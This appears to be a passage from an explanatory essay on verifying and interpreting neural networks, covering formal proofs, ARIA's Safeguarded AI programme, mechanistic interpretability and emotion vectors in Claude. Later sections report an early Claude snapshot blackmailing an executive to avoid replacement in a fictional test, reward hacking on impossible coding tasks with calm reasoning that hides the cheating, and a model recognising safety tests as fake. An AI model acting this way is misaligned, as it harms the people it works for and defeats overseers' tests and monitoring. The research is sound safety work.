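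Another of the competition's problems shows how hard that is. It uses small networks that could act as filters for a chatbot, for example by recognising when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which define a point. The developers reword a question in several ways, draw the smallest box that contains all the resulting points, and use the verifier to try to prove that the filter recognises every point in the box. But some ways of asking the question will fall outside the box, and some points inside it may not correspond to any sentence. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

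### Why Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out

Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation published in 1953, applies to any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack. It shows that no single method can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has that property. This may seem to make it hopeless to try to prove properties of a collision-avoidance network.

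To see why, suppose we had a checker that could determine whether any given program will ever output the word "fire". We could take any program P and write a second program that runs P with its output hidden, then outputs "fire" if P finishes. By running the checker on the second program, we could find out whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for all programs, so the checker can't exist.

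However, this leaves plenty of room for verification. A program whose only instruction is to print "wait" will never output "fire", which is easy to prove. A checker can also be correct whenever it gives a verdict, as long as it sometimes returns "unknown", and engineers can refuse to install any program that gets that result. They only have to verify the program they intend to use, not every possible program, and they can design it to be easy to check.

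Rice's theorem does not prevent verification of the ACAS Xu networks, because each performs a fixed number of operations and then stops. Splitting into cases would eventually settle any of the ten properties. Reluplex did not settle property 7 because it reached the time limit. An AI agent that writes and runs its own programs is closer to the general case covered by Rice's theorem, and its designers might have to restrict it to programs that come with a proof.

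### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to use proofs to control much more capable systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose a scheme with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the AI will meet the specification if the world model is right.

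Suppose an AI system controls the drain of a water tank. According to the world model, rain raises the water by at most 3 cm a minute, and the open drain lowers it by 5 cm a minute. The specification is that the water must never rise above 200 cm. The AI proposes to check the level once a minute and open the drain whenever it is above 190 cm. If the level is 190 cm or less at one check, it can reach at most 193 cm by the next. If it is above 190 cm, the drain opens and the level falls by at least 2 cm over the next minute. A tank that starts at or below 190 cm will therefore never go above 193 cm, so the proposal meets the specification.

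The proof doesn't depend on how the AI came up with its proposal, which is an important advantage over Reluplex, which has to work through the network itself. The AI could be far too large to verify, as long as it writes its plan as a short program and supplies a proof. Finding a proof can be very hard, but a small, trusted program can check it. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a related approach, in which researchers trained a network to add numbers, automatically turned what it had learned into ordinary code, and proved the code correct for all numbers. The speaker calls this a toy example, but he would still make it illegal to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) without at least a numerical limit on its risk.

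The tank also shows how the scheme can fail. If a storm raises the water by 8 cm a minute, the tank overflows even though the proof is correct. If the drain empties into a neighbour's cellar, the system floods the cellar while still meeting its specification.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that a proof usually can't provide strong guarantees about how a system will behave in the physical world. A proof applies to symbols that follow known rules. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of such rules, he says, and even if they did, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive such guarantees. He adds that engineers have known about these limits for decades and finds it puzzling that leading advocates of verified AI have mostly dismissed them.

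In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another critic makes his strongest case with biology. He estimates that one proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. He approves of using AI to write verified software, but doesn't think this can replace work on the safety of AI itself. He also doubts that developers who insisted on verified tools instead of generally capable AI could compete.

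Steve Omohundro, who supports the proposal, replied under the post. He accepts most of Dickson's specific criticisms and concedes that the limited use of formal methods so far is some evidence of serious obstacles. But he expects more dangerous adversaries and AI that is much better at mathematics within a decade, so past experience may be a poor guide. He also agrees that safety depends on the whole system. For a self-driving car, he wants certificates that a machine can check and mathematical models at every level, up to criminals who might use hijacked cars to block a road.

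Better mathematicians would help find proofs but wouldn't supply the missing facts about cells or storms, so this reply only partly answers Dickson. A more convincing reply is that a world model can allow for ignorance. The tank's designers could assume up to 10 cm of rain a minute and fit a larger drain. In *Safeguarded AI*, a plan for a British research programme, Nora Ammann describes models that include this kind of uncertainty and specifications that limit the probability of harm. She also wants running systems to compare incoming observations with the model. A rain gauge that registers 8 cm a minute would then trigger an alarm before the tank overflows.

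This works if the designers know what to be uncertain about. A tank has one main source of water, and they can measure it. An AI system that advises millions of people can cause harm in ways that no one has described, and a wide margin on the wrong quantity won't prevent that harm. Dickson's objection therefore doesn't defeat the proposal in every case, but it makes the proposal much less plausible as a general solution for advanced AI than as a way of building particular machines.

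### A British programme changes course

Ammann's programme is the largest practical test of these ideas so far. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA, has backed it with £59 million, and Dalrymple was its first director. He originally planned to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, such as running an electricity grid. The programme would then help persuade governments and companies to use powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

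Both parts of the plan have since changed. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a competition to choose a team to train specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably learn the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work into tools for writing and checking proofs. Dalrymple later became an adviser, and Ammann took over as director.

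ARIA also dropped the planned second phase of its projects on physical systems such as power grids and supply chains, although the existing projects will finish. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that the original plan assumed developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and that this assumption has proved wrong. Ammann adds that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme runs until the end of 2027 and now concentrates on cybersecurity, including eight new ARIA projects that share £22 million. These range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

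The agency's stated reasons for the move concern the speed of AI progress and the politics, and it does not say that Dickson was right. But it has moved towards software, where his objection is weakest. The rules of a programming language are complete and written down, so a proof about software needs far fewer assumptions about the world than a proof about a supply chain.

People still have to decide what to prove. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as AI does more of the proving, so part of the programme studies how people can write and inspect them. One of Dalrymple's ideas for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections in power grids and water systems. A firewall is a program that controls which data can enter a network. A proof could establish that it blocks everything its rules forbid, but whoever writes the rules would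 still have to know which connections are dangerous.

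## Taking a trained network apart completely

Verifiers proved facts about the collision-avoidance networks without explaining how the networks choose a turn. Other researchers look for that explanation by reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished machine operates. They can record and change any part of a digital machine. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether this access and enough patience would explain a machine, using a chip that engineers already understood.

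The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an early Atari games console. Another team had photographed it under a microscope and mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors, the switches that do the computing. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run video games. Jonas and Kording ran the start of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on it, and analysed the simulated chip's activity with standard methods from neuroscience.

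### The Donkey Kong transistor

In one experiment, they forced each transistor, one at a time, to stay switched on and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Doing this stopped all three games for 1,560 transistors, two games for 200, and only one game for 186.

The chip's transistors, including those 186, do small jobs such as helping to add two digits, so none of them is a "Donkey Kong transistor". A game fails if it needs a disabled transistor's job before its first picture appears. Similarly, a calculator that can no longer carry will still add 2 and 3 but not 7 and 5, although it never had a part for 7 + 5. Losing an ability after damage therefore doesn't show that the damaged part was devoted to that ability, and the same caution applies to Damasio's brain-injured patients.

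The other methods also found real patterns that explained little. Some transistors switched most often at a particular screen brightness, though the five examples Jonas and Kording present have no direct role in setting it. Activity averaged over patches of the chip had rhythms like those in a brain, but they were by-products of the computation. A statistical test for influence correctly found that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which collects results. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Another method picked out the clock signal that synchronizes the chip, which is important but reveals almost nothing about what the chip computes.

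An engineering student would explain the chip differently. The chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, sends numbers to a unit that adds or subtracts them, and stores the result. The adder consists of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. None of the methods recovered this hierarchy.

People designed the chip, so it can be understood. But Jonas and Kording used fairly basic versions of the methods, and only while three games were starting up. They think that disabling transistors would have revealed more if the chip had been repeating a single operation, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known to expect them. So besides complete access to the parts, they needed a good guess about what the parts do together and a task simple enough to test it.

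### Addition on a clock face

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on a much simpler task, which was to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. This is called modular addition, and people do it when they work out a later time on a clock. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because 9 + 5 is 14 and the clock starts again after 12.

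We can do the same sum by turning a clock hand. Each hour is a turn of 30 degrees, so 9 is a turn of 270 degrees and 5 is a turn of 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, so the hand points to 2.

The network represents each number by a position on a circle. If *w* is the angle for one step, the number *a* has the height cos(*wa*) and the sideways position sin(*wa*). The network then combines the positions of *a* and *b* using two identities from school trigonometry:

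cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) × cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) × sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) × cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) × sin(*wb*)

On the clock, 9 has height 0 and sideways position −1, while 5 has height −0.87 and sideways position 0.5. The first line gives a height of 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives a sideways position of (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. This is the position of the 2.

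Finally, the network scores every possible answer *c* by computing cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.

A single circle would leave very little room for error. The network uses five, and one step turns them by 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 parts in 113, respectively. These five numbers are the network's key frequencies. On the first circle, eight steps make 112/113 of a turn, which is almost back to the start, so an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. The other circles have different near misses. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and the answer that is wrong by 8 scores only about 1.4.

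### How the team checked the explanation

The pattern alone would not have been enough, as the chip's rhythms show. Nanda and colleagues therefore traced the waves through the network's weights and activations, then changed the network to test whether their explanation predicted the result. The network did much worse when they removed any of the five key frequencies from its output, and slightly better when they removed everything else.

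They also replaced the activations of 433 of the network's 512 hidden units with simple formulas, each using waves of a single frequency, and the network's accuracy didn't change. This comes close to a standard that Jonas and Kording discuss, that we understand a part if we can describe it well enough to replace it with a synthetic one. The other 79 units fitted such formulas less closely, so they remain less well explained. Still, a few lines of trigonometry predict the network's answers to all 12,769 possible sums, and few trained networks have explanations this short and well tested.

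Nanda and colleagues also used the explanation to track how the network learned. They trained it on 30% of the sums. It soon memorised those but kept failing on the rest, until its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. By measuring the key frequencies, the team found that the clock mechanism had been growing since about pass 1,400. Testing the network's answers could not have revealed this, because its test results stayed poor for thousands of passes while the mechanism grew.

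### Same answers, different method

A short explanation of one network may be wrong for another that gives the same answers. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. Some used the clock method, but others used a method the team named Pizza.

A Pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the point midway between the two inputs. On an ordinary clock, 9 and 5 add up to 2, and so do 8 and 6. The midpoint of each pair lies in the direction of 7. For every pair with that sum, the midpoint is on the line through 1 and 7, so the network can determine the answer from the line the midpoint is on.

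The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the clock. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 11 and 5, although the sums differ. No two of 59 evenly spaced numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. The network makes up for this by combining several circles. One Pizza network got 33% of the sums right with only one circle left in place and 91% with three.

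The method depended on the network's design. Networks that relied more on attention tended to learn the Clock, because attention makes it easier to multiply two inputs. Those that relied more on their other layers tended to learn the Pizza. Many learned neither. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that mastered the task arranged the numbers in circles, and Zhong and colleagues left the methods of the others for future work.

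Their results also show how a wrong explanation can look good. When they isolated single circles in a Pizza network, the clock formula accounted for about 75% of the variation in the network's output scores, while the Pizza formula accounted for 99%. A researcher who had never thought of the Pizza formula might have accepted the clock formula and attributed the remaining 25% to noise.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the different solutions share one abstract algorithm. Even if they do, predicting a particular network's errors still requires the details of its algorithm, because the Pizza network has trouble with nearly opposite numbers and the Clock network doesn't.

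A network can look complicated because researchers are describing it in the wrong terms, so failing to find a short explanation doesn't show that there isn't one. Networks that multiply modulo a prime number seemed to use every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that they turn multiplication into addition. For example, dividing 3² by 7 leaves a remainder of 2, and dividing 3³ by 7 leaves 6. To multiply 2 by 6 modulo 7, we can add the exponents to get 3⁵, which leaves 5, the same remainder as 12. Once the researchers ordered the numbers by their exponents, they could see that the networks had a simple structure.

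### Shorter proofs from better explanations

An explanation of how a network works can also make it easier to prove how well it performs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The team could try all of the nearly 16.8 million possible inputs and compare the results of shorter proofs with the true accuracy.

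The networks use a simple method. They pay more attention to larger numbers, with each step up in size multiplying the attention by about 3.4, and copy whatever they attend to most. Gross and colleagues used different amounts of this explanation in their proofs, with these average results:

| What the proof uses | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it runs the network on every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
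| The separate paths that information takes through the network | About 34 million | 95.31% |
| The whole explanation | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof is shorter because, in a network this simple, success on certain simple inputs guarantees success on more complicated ones. To prove that the network gets 10, 20, 60, 30 right, we need only check inputs that contain 60, 30 and just one of the other two numbers. The third proof also relies on attention rising steadily with the size of the number. It groups the smaller numbers together and assumes that the network always receives the most troublesome one.

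That assumption makes the proof shorter but weakens its guarantee. The network's accuracy doesn't change, but the proof has to cover the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose a calculation has five steps, each with an unexplained error of up to 1 in either direction. The errors may nearly cancel in practice, but unless we know why they do, a proof has to allow for a total error of 5. In one of the team's attempts, small errors added up until the guarantee was worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short reason why the errors cancel. This is a serious obstacle for large models, which have many more layers in which errors could add up.

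These proofs guarantee average accuracy, unlike the case-splitting proofs for aircraft networks. An accuracy of at least 95.31% allows about 787,000 wrong answers, and the figure alone doesn't measure how bad any of them would be.

Compact proofs may be more useful as a test of explanations. Among proofs of similar length, Gross and colleagues obtained better guarantees for networks that matched the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents the method as a way to grade explanations on both accuracy and simplicity. This is stricter than measuring how much of the variation a formula accounts for, because a proof must also cover the variation that would otherwise be treated as noise.

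### Tracing steps in a language model

Language models do far more than add or compare numbers, and their individual units often respond to several unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku using a second, more readable model. This replacement model, described in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, replaces parts of the original with new components trained to approximate them. It has 30 million components, called features, and only a few are active at a time. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

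They then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how active features influence one another and the answer to one prompt. When asked to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A more direct route from Dallas to Austin was active at the same time.

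The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Claude itself. They suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, and Claude answered "Sacramento". In another example, Claude completed a rhyming couplet with the word "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active before the second line began, and changing them changed the ending. The team found such planning in about half the poems it examined.

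These experiments are good evidence that the steps were real, but they came from the successful cases. The team roughly estimated that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Part of what remains appears in the graphs as error nodes, which are the difference between Claude's activations and the replacement model's. Nobody can interpret these nodes. The method also takes Claude's attention patterns as given, so a graph can show that the model used information about Dallas without explaining why it attended to that word. Researchers then remove the weaker connections and group similar features by hand, which makes the graph readable but leaves out more detail.

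Each graph also covers only one prompt, so the Dallas graph can't be used to predict what Claude will do when someone asks it for help with a bank transfer. The clock explanation, by contrast, covers every sum the small network can receive. More people can now look for such explanations because Anthropic has released software that draws the graphs for models with public weights (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Wider use will produce more examples but won't by itself explain the error nodes.

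### How complete an explanation has to be

Some researchers have responded by training models that are easier to take apart. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a team at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each unit has only a few connections. The team could then trace compact mechanisms for simple tasks, such as closing quoted text in a Python program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. These models need far more computing power than ordinary ones of similar ability, and explaining them doesn't explain the models people already use.

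Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models in near-complete detail. It now favours specific safety problems on which researchers can measure whether looking inside a model helps. The change is a notable judgement about how far the success with the modular-addition network extends, because Nanda was the lead researcher on that work.

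Settling for a partial explanation of a network makes sense if the purpose is to find faults, because it may still expose a dangerous mechanism. Ruling out such mechanisms requires an explanation without important gaps, just as an auditor who has read only a quarter of a company's accounts can't certify that there is no fraud. Researchers who stop aiming for a complete explanation therefore also give up, at least for now, the strongest assurance that reverse engineering could offer.

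*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) shows how useful a partial view can be. Its method, the Jacobian lens, measures how small changes in a model's activations affect the words the model is likely to produce, both immediately and later. Averaging over a thousand prompts separates what an activation generally leads the model to write from its effect in a particular text. Researchers can use this to translate the activations at any point into a short list of words. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer.

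The team calls the part of the model's activity it can read this way the J-space. When the team suppressed it, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. According to Anthropic's summary, the model also doesn't need the J-space to recall simple facts or use correct grammar. The J-space is therefore only a small part of the model's computation, but it matters a great deal for the deliberate reasoning that safety researchers most want to inspect.

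In some safety tests, the list contained words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model represented the situation as a test. When Gurnee and colleagues removed these representations, the model sometimes showed harmful behaviour that the original test had missed. Such words therefore give developers good reason to distrust a reassuring result. Their absence is much less informative, because the basic lens finds only single-token concepts, its readings are mostly unintelligible in the first third of the model's layers, and most of the processing lies outside the J-space.

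## Emotion representations that change a language model's choices

Researchers can test whether one factor affects a network's decisions without explaining the whole network. If they can locate the factor in the network's activations, they can strengthen or weaken it, keep the input the same, and see whether the decision changes. Sofroniew and colleagues did this with representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they strengthened a pattern linked to desperation, the model became more likely to blackmail someone and to cheat on programming tasks.

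### From stories to emotion vectors

The team listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm", "desperate" and "brooding". For each word, Claude wrote one-paragraph stories about a character who experiences that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics, for a total of 205,200 stories. The researchers read ten stories for each of 30 emotions to check that they contained the intended emotion.

They then ran the stories through the model and recorded its activations. They averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, because the opening words of a story may not reveal any emotion. For each emotion, they averaged over all its stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. The result is an emotion vector, a list of numbers that describes how the model's activations for stories about one emotion differ from those for emotional stories in general.

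Suppose a layer has only two activations, which average (5, 3) in desperate stories, (1, 3) in calm ones and (3, 6) in joyful ones. The overall average is (3, 4), so the "desperate" vector is (5 − 3, 3 − 4) = (2, −1).

Some of this difference may have nothing to do with emotion. If the desperate stories contained more dialogue, for example, the vector would partly detect dialogue. To reduce this problem, the team recorded the model's activations on emotionally neutral transcripts, found the directions that accounted for half of the variation among them, and removed those directions from every emotion vector. If neutral texts in the two-number example differ only in the second number, removing that direction leaves (2, 0). The main results also held without this step. Sofroniew and colleagues think some confounds from the stories probably remain.

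Once researchers have a vector, they can measure how strongly the model's activations point in that direction as it processes new text. They can also steer the model by adding a multiple of the vector to its activations. They express the steering strength as a fraction of the activations' average length. If that length is 5 in the example, steering at a strength of 0.5 adds 2.5 along the vector and changes activations of (4, 7) to (6.5, 7). The network then continues computing with the new numbers.

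### Changing only the dose

A vector made from stories about fear might detect only frightening words. To rule this out, the team wrote messages in which a single number determined how alarming the situation was. In one, a user tells Claude how much Tylenol (paracetamol) he has taken for back pain. The doses ranged from 500 to 16,000 mg, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior*. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before Claude's reply, and the "calm" vector became less active.

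*Anthropic обнаружила «эмоциональные векторы» в Claude и научилась управлять ими*, an article on the Russian-language news site The Insider, describes a similar test that changed only the age a user's sister had reached. As the age rose, the "sad" vector weakened and the "happy" one strengthened.

In another version of the Tylenol question, the user cheerfully says his pain has gone and asks for help getting more tablets. The "terrified" vector was still more active when he had taken 8,000 mg than when he had taken 1,000 mg. This difference was clear only in the later layers, after the network had combined the number with the words around it. The user expressed no fear, so the vector must have reflected the danger he was in rather than his mood.

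### Choosing between activities

The next experiment tested whether the vectors affect what the model prefers. The team wrote descriptions of 64 activities, from helpful and engaging ones to unpleasant and unsafe ones, and asked Claude to choose between every pair in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players by their wins and losses. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping someone defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583.

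The researchers also asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and measured the emotion vectors as it processed the description. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to have high ratings (a correlation of 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match), while those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to have low ratings (−0.74).

These correlations could arise even if the vectors don't influence the choice. Safety training might make Claude reject fraud, for example, while the description of fraud separately activates the "hostile" vector. To test for influence, the team steered the model at a strength of 0.5 while the model read the descriptions of 32 activities, and left the other 32 unsteered. Steering with "blissful" raised the ratings of the steered activities by an average of 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale,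 an activity that the model chose over a given alternative half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time after gaining 212 points, and about 15% of the time after losing 303.

The team repeated this with 35 vectors. The more closely a vector had correlated with the model's preferences, the more it changed them when the team steered with it (a correlation of 0.85). This is strong evidence that the vectors can influence the model's choices. But the choices were hypothetical, and Elliot's test results show that a person's answers to hypothetical questions may reveal little about his conduct. Sofroniew and colleagues also tested the vectors in situations where the model had to act.

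### Blackmail at a fictional company

In one of these tests, Claude plays Alex, an assistant that handles email for a fictional company. Alex learns from the emails that the company is about to replace it with another AI system. It also learns that the chief technology officer, who is in charge of the replacement, is having an affair. Alex could threaten to expose the affair unless he cancels the replacement.

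The "desperate" vector became active as the model read emails in which the officer begged a colleague to keep quiet. It became active again as the model reasoned about its own position, and peaked when the model noted that "only 7 minutes remain" and decided on blackmail. The activation returned to normal once the model went back to sending ordinary emails.

Sofroniew and colleagues ran this test on an early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which chose blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of similar scenarios. The released model rarely chooses blackmail, so this figure doesn't indicate how often Claude would blackmail a real employer. But the 22% rate is useful for an experiment on causes because steering can raise or lower it.

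| Change to the model's activations | What happened |
|---|---|
| More "desperate" | More blackmail |
| More "calm" | Less blackmail |
| Less "calm" | Extreme replies, such as "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL." |
| Moderately more "angry" | More blackmail |
| Much more "angry" | The model told the whole company about the affair |
| Less "nervous" | More blackmail |

The Insider reports that steering with "desperate" raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%. Goldenberg and Gross give the same figures but attribute the rise to strengthening "desperate" and suppressing "calm" together. They also report that steering the opposite way reduced the rate to 0%.

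A safety test that counted only blackmail would record the result for "angry" as an improvement, even though the model harmed the officer by telling everyone the secret. The model also lost its leverage, because a threat to reveal a secret works only until the secret is out.

The result for "nervous" comes close to the comparison missing from Payne's war games, because it compares a model with a copy of itself that has less of something like fear, and the copy behaved worse. Arkin expected a robot to behave better without the fear that makes soldiers shoot too soon, which is plausible in his example. Here, however, a state that resembles nervousness seems to have kept the model from a reckless act. Whether removing fear makes a machine safer therefore depends on what the fear would have prevented.

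An independent experiment found a similar result in a much smaller model, Google's Gemma 3 12B. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* describes a single direction from "calm" to "desperate", made from 20 pairs of sentences that differed only in emotion. Without steering, the model chose blackmail in 67% of runs. Steering it towards calm reduced this to 13%, and steering it towards desperation raised it to 80%.

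With only 15 to 20 runs in each condition, the fall in blackmail under calm steering is much more convincing than the rise under desperation steering. In 15 runs, the reported rates would mean 10 cases of blackmail without steering, 2 with calm and 12 with desperation. A difference of two cases could easily be due to chance. One in five of the runs steered toward desperation also produced incoherent text.

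A model that writes incoherent text can't blackmail anyone, so a push could stop blackmail just by disrupting the model. The push towards calm did more than that. When the experimenter doubled it, blackmail disappeared and 73% of the outputs were still coherent, while pushes of the same size in four random directions left no coherent output.

In the same experiment, another direction could distinguish runs that would end in blackmail from the rest, at least by the end of the model's reasoning. But steering against it lowered the blackmail rate only to between 53% and 60%, a drop that could be due to chance. A pattern that predicts a decision may therefore be useless for changing it, so researchers still need to test the pattern by steering.

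### Cheating without visible emotion

Sofroniew and colleagues also gave Claude programming tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately. In one, it had to write a function that summed a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first program was correct but too slow. After further failures, Claude found that all the lists in the tests shared a mathematical property, and it used a shortcut that worked only for such lists.

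Suppose every test list rose in equal steps, like 2, 4, 6, 8. A program could multiply the average of the first and last numbers, 5, by the number of entries, 4, and get the correct total of 20 without using the other numbers. Given 2, 4, 6, 100, it would return 204, although the total is 112. The program passes the tests but can't be relied on to add up other lists. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the model scores well without doing the task the score is meant to measure.

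The "desperate" vector was weak during Claude's first attempt, grew stronger after each failure and peaked when the model considered cheating with a shortcut. The vector subsided once the shortcut passed the tests. In steering experiments on a set of similar tasks, strengthening the "desperate" vector increased cheating, while strengthening the "calm" vector reduced it. The Insider reports that cheating rose from 5% to 70%.

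When the researchers turned "calm" down, the model cheated more and its text became agitated, with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and a question about whether it was supposed to cheat. Turning "desperate" up increased cheating by just as much, but in some of these cases the model's written reasoning was methodical and showed no emotion. A supervisor who checked that reasoning for signs of distress would have had no warning of the cheating.

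The vacuum robot with the flat battery showed the reverse. Its model wrote pages about its anxiety but kept trying to dock as instructed. Emotional text and changes in conduct can therefore each occur without the other. A machine that explains its choice calmly may look purely logical even when a state that works like desperation has affected the choice.

Desperation may not be the only state with this effect. *Breaking Bad* (2026) steered a model with a vector representing a task that is going badly. On one impossible task, the model cheated 41% of the time without steering, 75% with the vector, and 87% with the vector at double the strength. The paper attributes the effect to a change in how long the model persists rather than to mere desperation.

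### Why human text leaves these patterns

Detecting anger helps a language model predict what an angry customer will write, and detecting desperation helps it predict what a character will do. In a novel, a desperate character who has learned a rival's secret may well use it against the rival. The model can apply the same knowledge to the assistant it plays.

If this explanation is right, other models trained on human writing should have similar vectors, even before anyone trains them to be assistants. Claude's emotion vectors differ mainly in how pleasant the emotion is, and this difference closely matches people's ratings of pleasantness (a correlation of 0.81). *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found correlations of 0.83 and 0.76 in two smaller models from other developers.

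*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) tested a pretrained version of Google's Gemma 2 27B, before post-training. This model also organised emotions by pleasantness, but a second dimension, from low to high intensity, narrowly failed a test of stability. In the two smaller models, the match with human ratings of intensity was also weak and depended heavily on which model wrote the stories.

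These results support the idea that the representations come from human text rather than from anything specific to Claude. They don't show that the representations influence behaviour in those models. Testing that would require separate steering experiments.

Post-training affects how often each representation becomes active. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it made "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" more active and intense emotions such as "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" less active. Sofroniew and colleagues expect models to have similar representations of hunger, tiredness and other human states, but they studied emotions because assistants express them so often.

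### A passing state, not a mood

The emotion vectors mostly reflect whichever emotion matters for the words the model is reading or about to write, so "desperate" activation during a test doesn't mean that Claude was in a desperate mood throughout. While Claude reads a frightened user's message, the vectors may reflect the user's fear, but just before the reply they change to suit the answer. Activations at that point had a correlation of 0.87 with the emotional content of the reply, compared with 0.59 for activations at the end of the user's message. If Claude writes a story, the vectors reflect the character's emotions and may return to Claude's own situation when the story ends.

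Earlier events can still affect how a model processes later text. In one test, a user says his marriage has been going either well or badly, then describes plans for an anniversary party, using the same words in both versions. In the later layers, the "happy" vector remained stronger when the marriage was going well while the model processed the party plans, especially just before it replied.

A model can also use attention to retrieve emotional information it computed for earlier words, much as someone with no memory of yesterday could work out yesterday's mood from a diary. Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence that a single set of activations stores the assistant's mood throughout a conversation. Arkin's guilt variable is more like a lasting emotion in this respect, because it keeps its value until someone resets it.

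The team does not claim that Claude feels anything. The "desperate" vector also became active when the model read the officer's pleading emails, but that does not mean the model felt the officer's desperation.

In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, the neuroscientist Nicole Rust compares this use of "emotion" to saying that a laptop has memory, which doesn't imply that the laptop experiences remembering. She thinks another word would have been better for what Anthropic found, but admits that one is hard to find.

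### Paying to punish an unfair split

Psychologists have also looked for effects of emotion in language models' choices without examining the models' activations. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) used a game in which one player divides 30 points between himself and a partner, either equally or as unevenly as 20 to 10. An observer with 10 points sees the split. She can accept it or give up between 0 and 9 of her points to reduce the first player's earnings to zero. She gains nothing by punishing him, so a purely selfish observer would never give up points to do it.

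The observers were 1,017 people and 4,068 participants simulated by four language models. Each simulated participant was given the age, gender and psychological test scores of one of the people. Every observer played 60 rounds, one for each combination of six splits and ten costs. After seeing each split, they rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt, and how intensely, on scales from −100 to 100, and then decided whether to punish.

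People punished more as the split became more unfair and less as punishment became more expensive. The language models behaved more as if they were following a simple rule. Their rate of punishment jumped as soon as the split changed from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed high. The cost also affected their choices less than it affected people's.

Liu and colleagues trained a statistical program to predict each decision from the unfairness of the split, the cost and the two emotion ratings. It correctly predicted 77% of the people's decisions and 88% to 99% of the models'. They then calculated how much each factor pushed the predictions towards punishment (positive numbers) or away from it (negative numbers).

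| Participants | Effect of reported emotion | Effect of cost |
|---|---|---|
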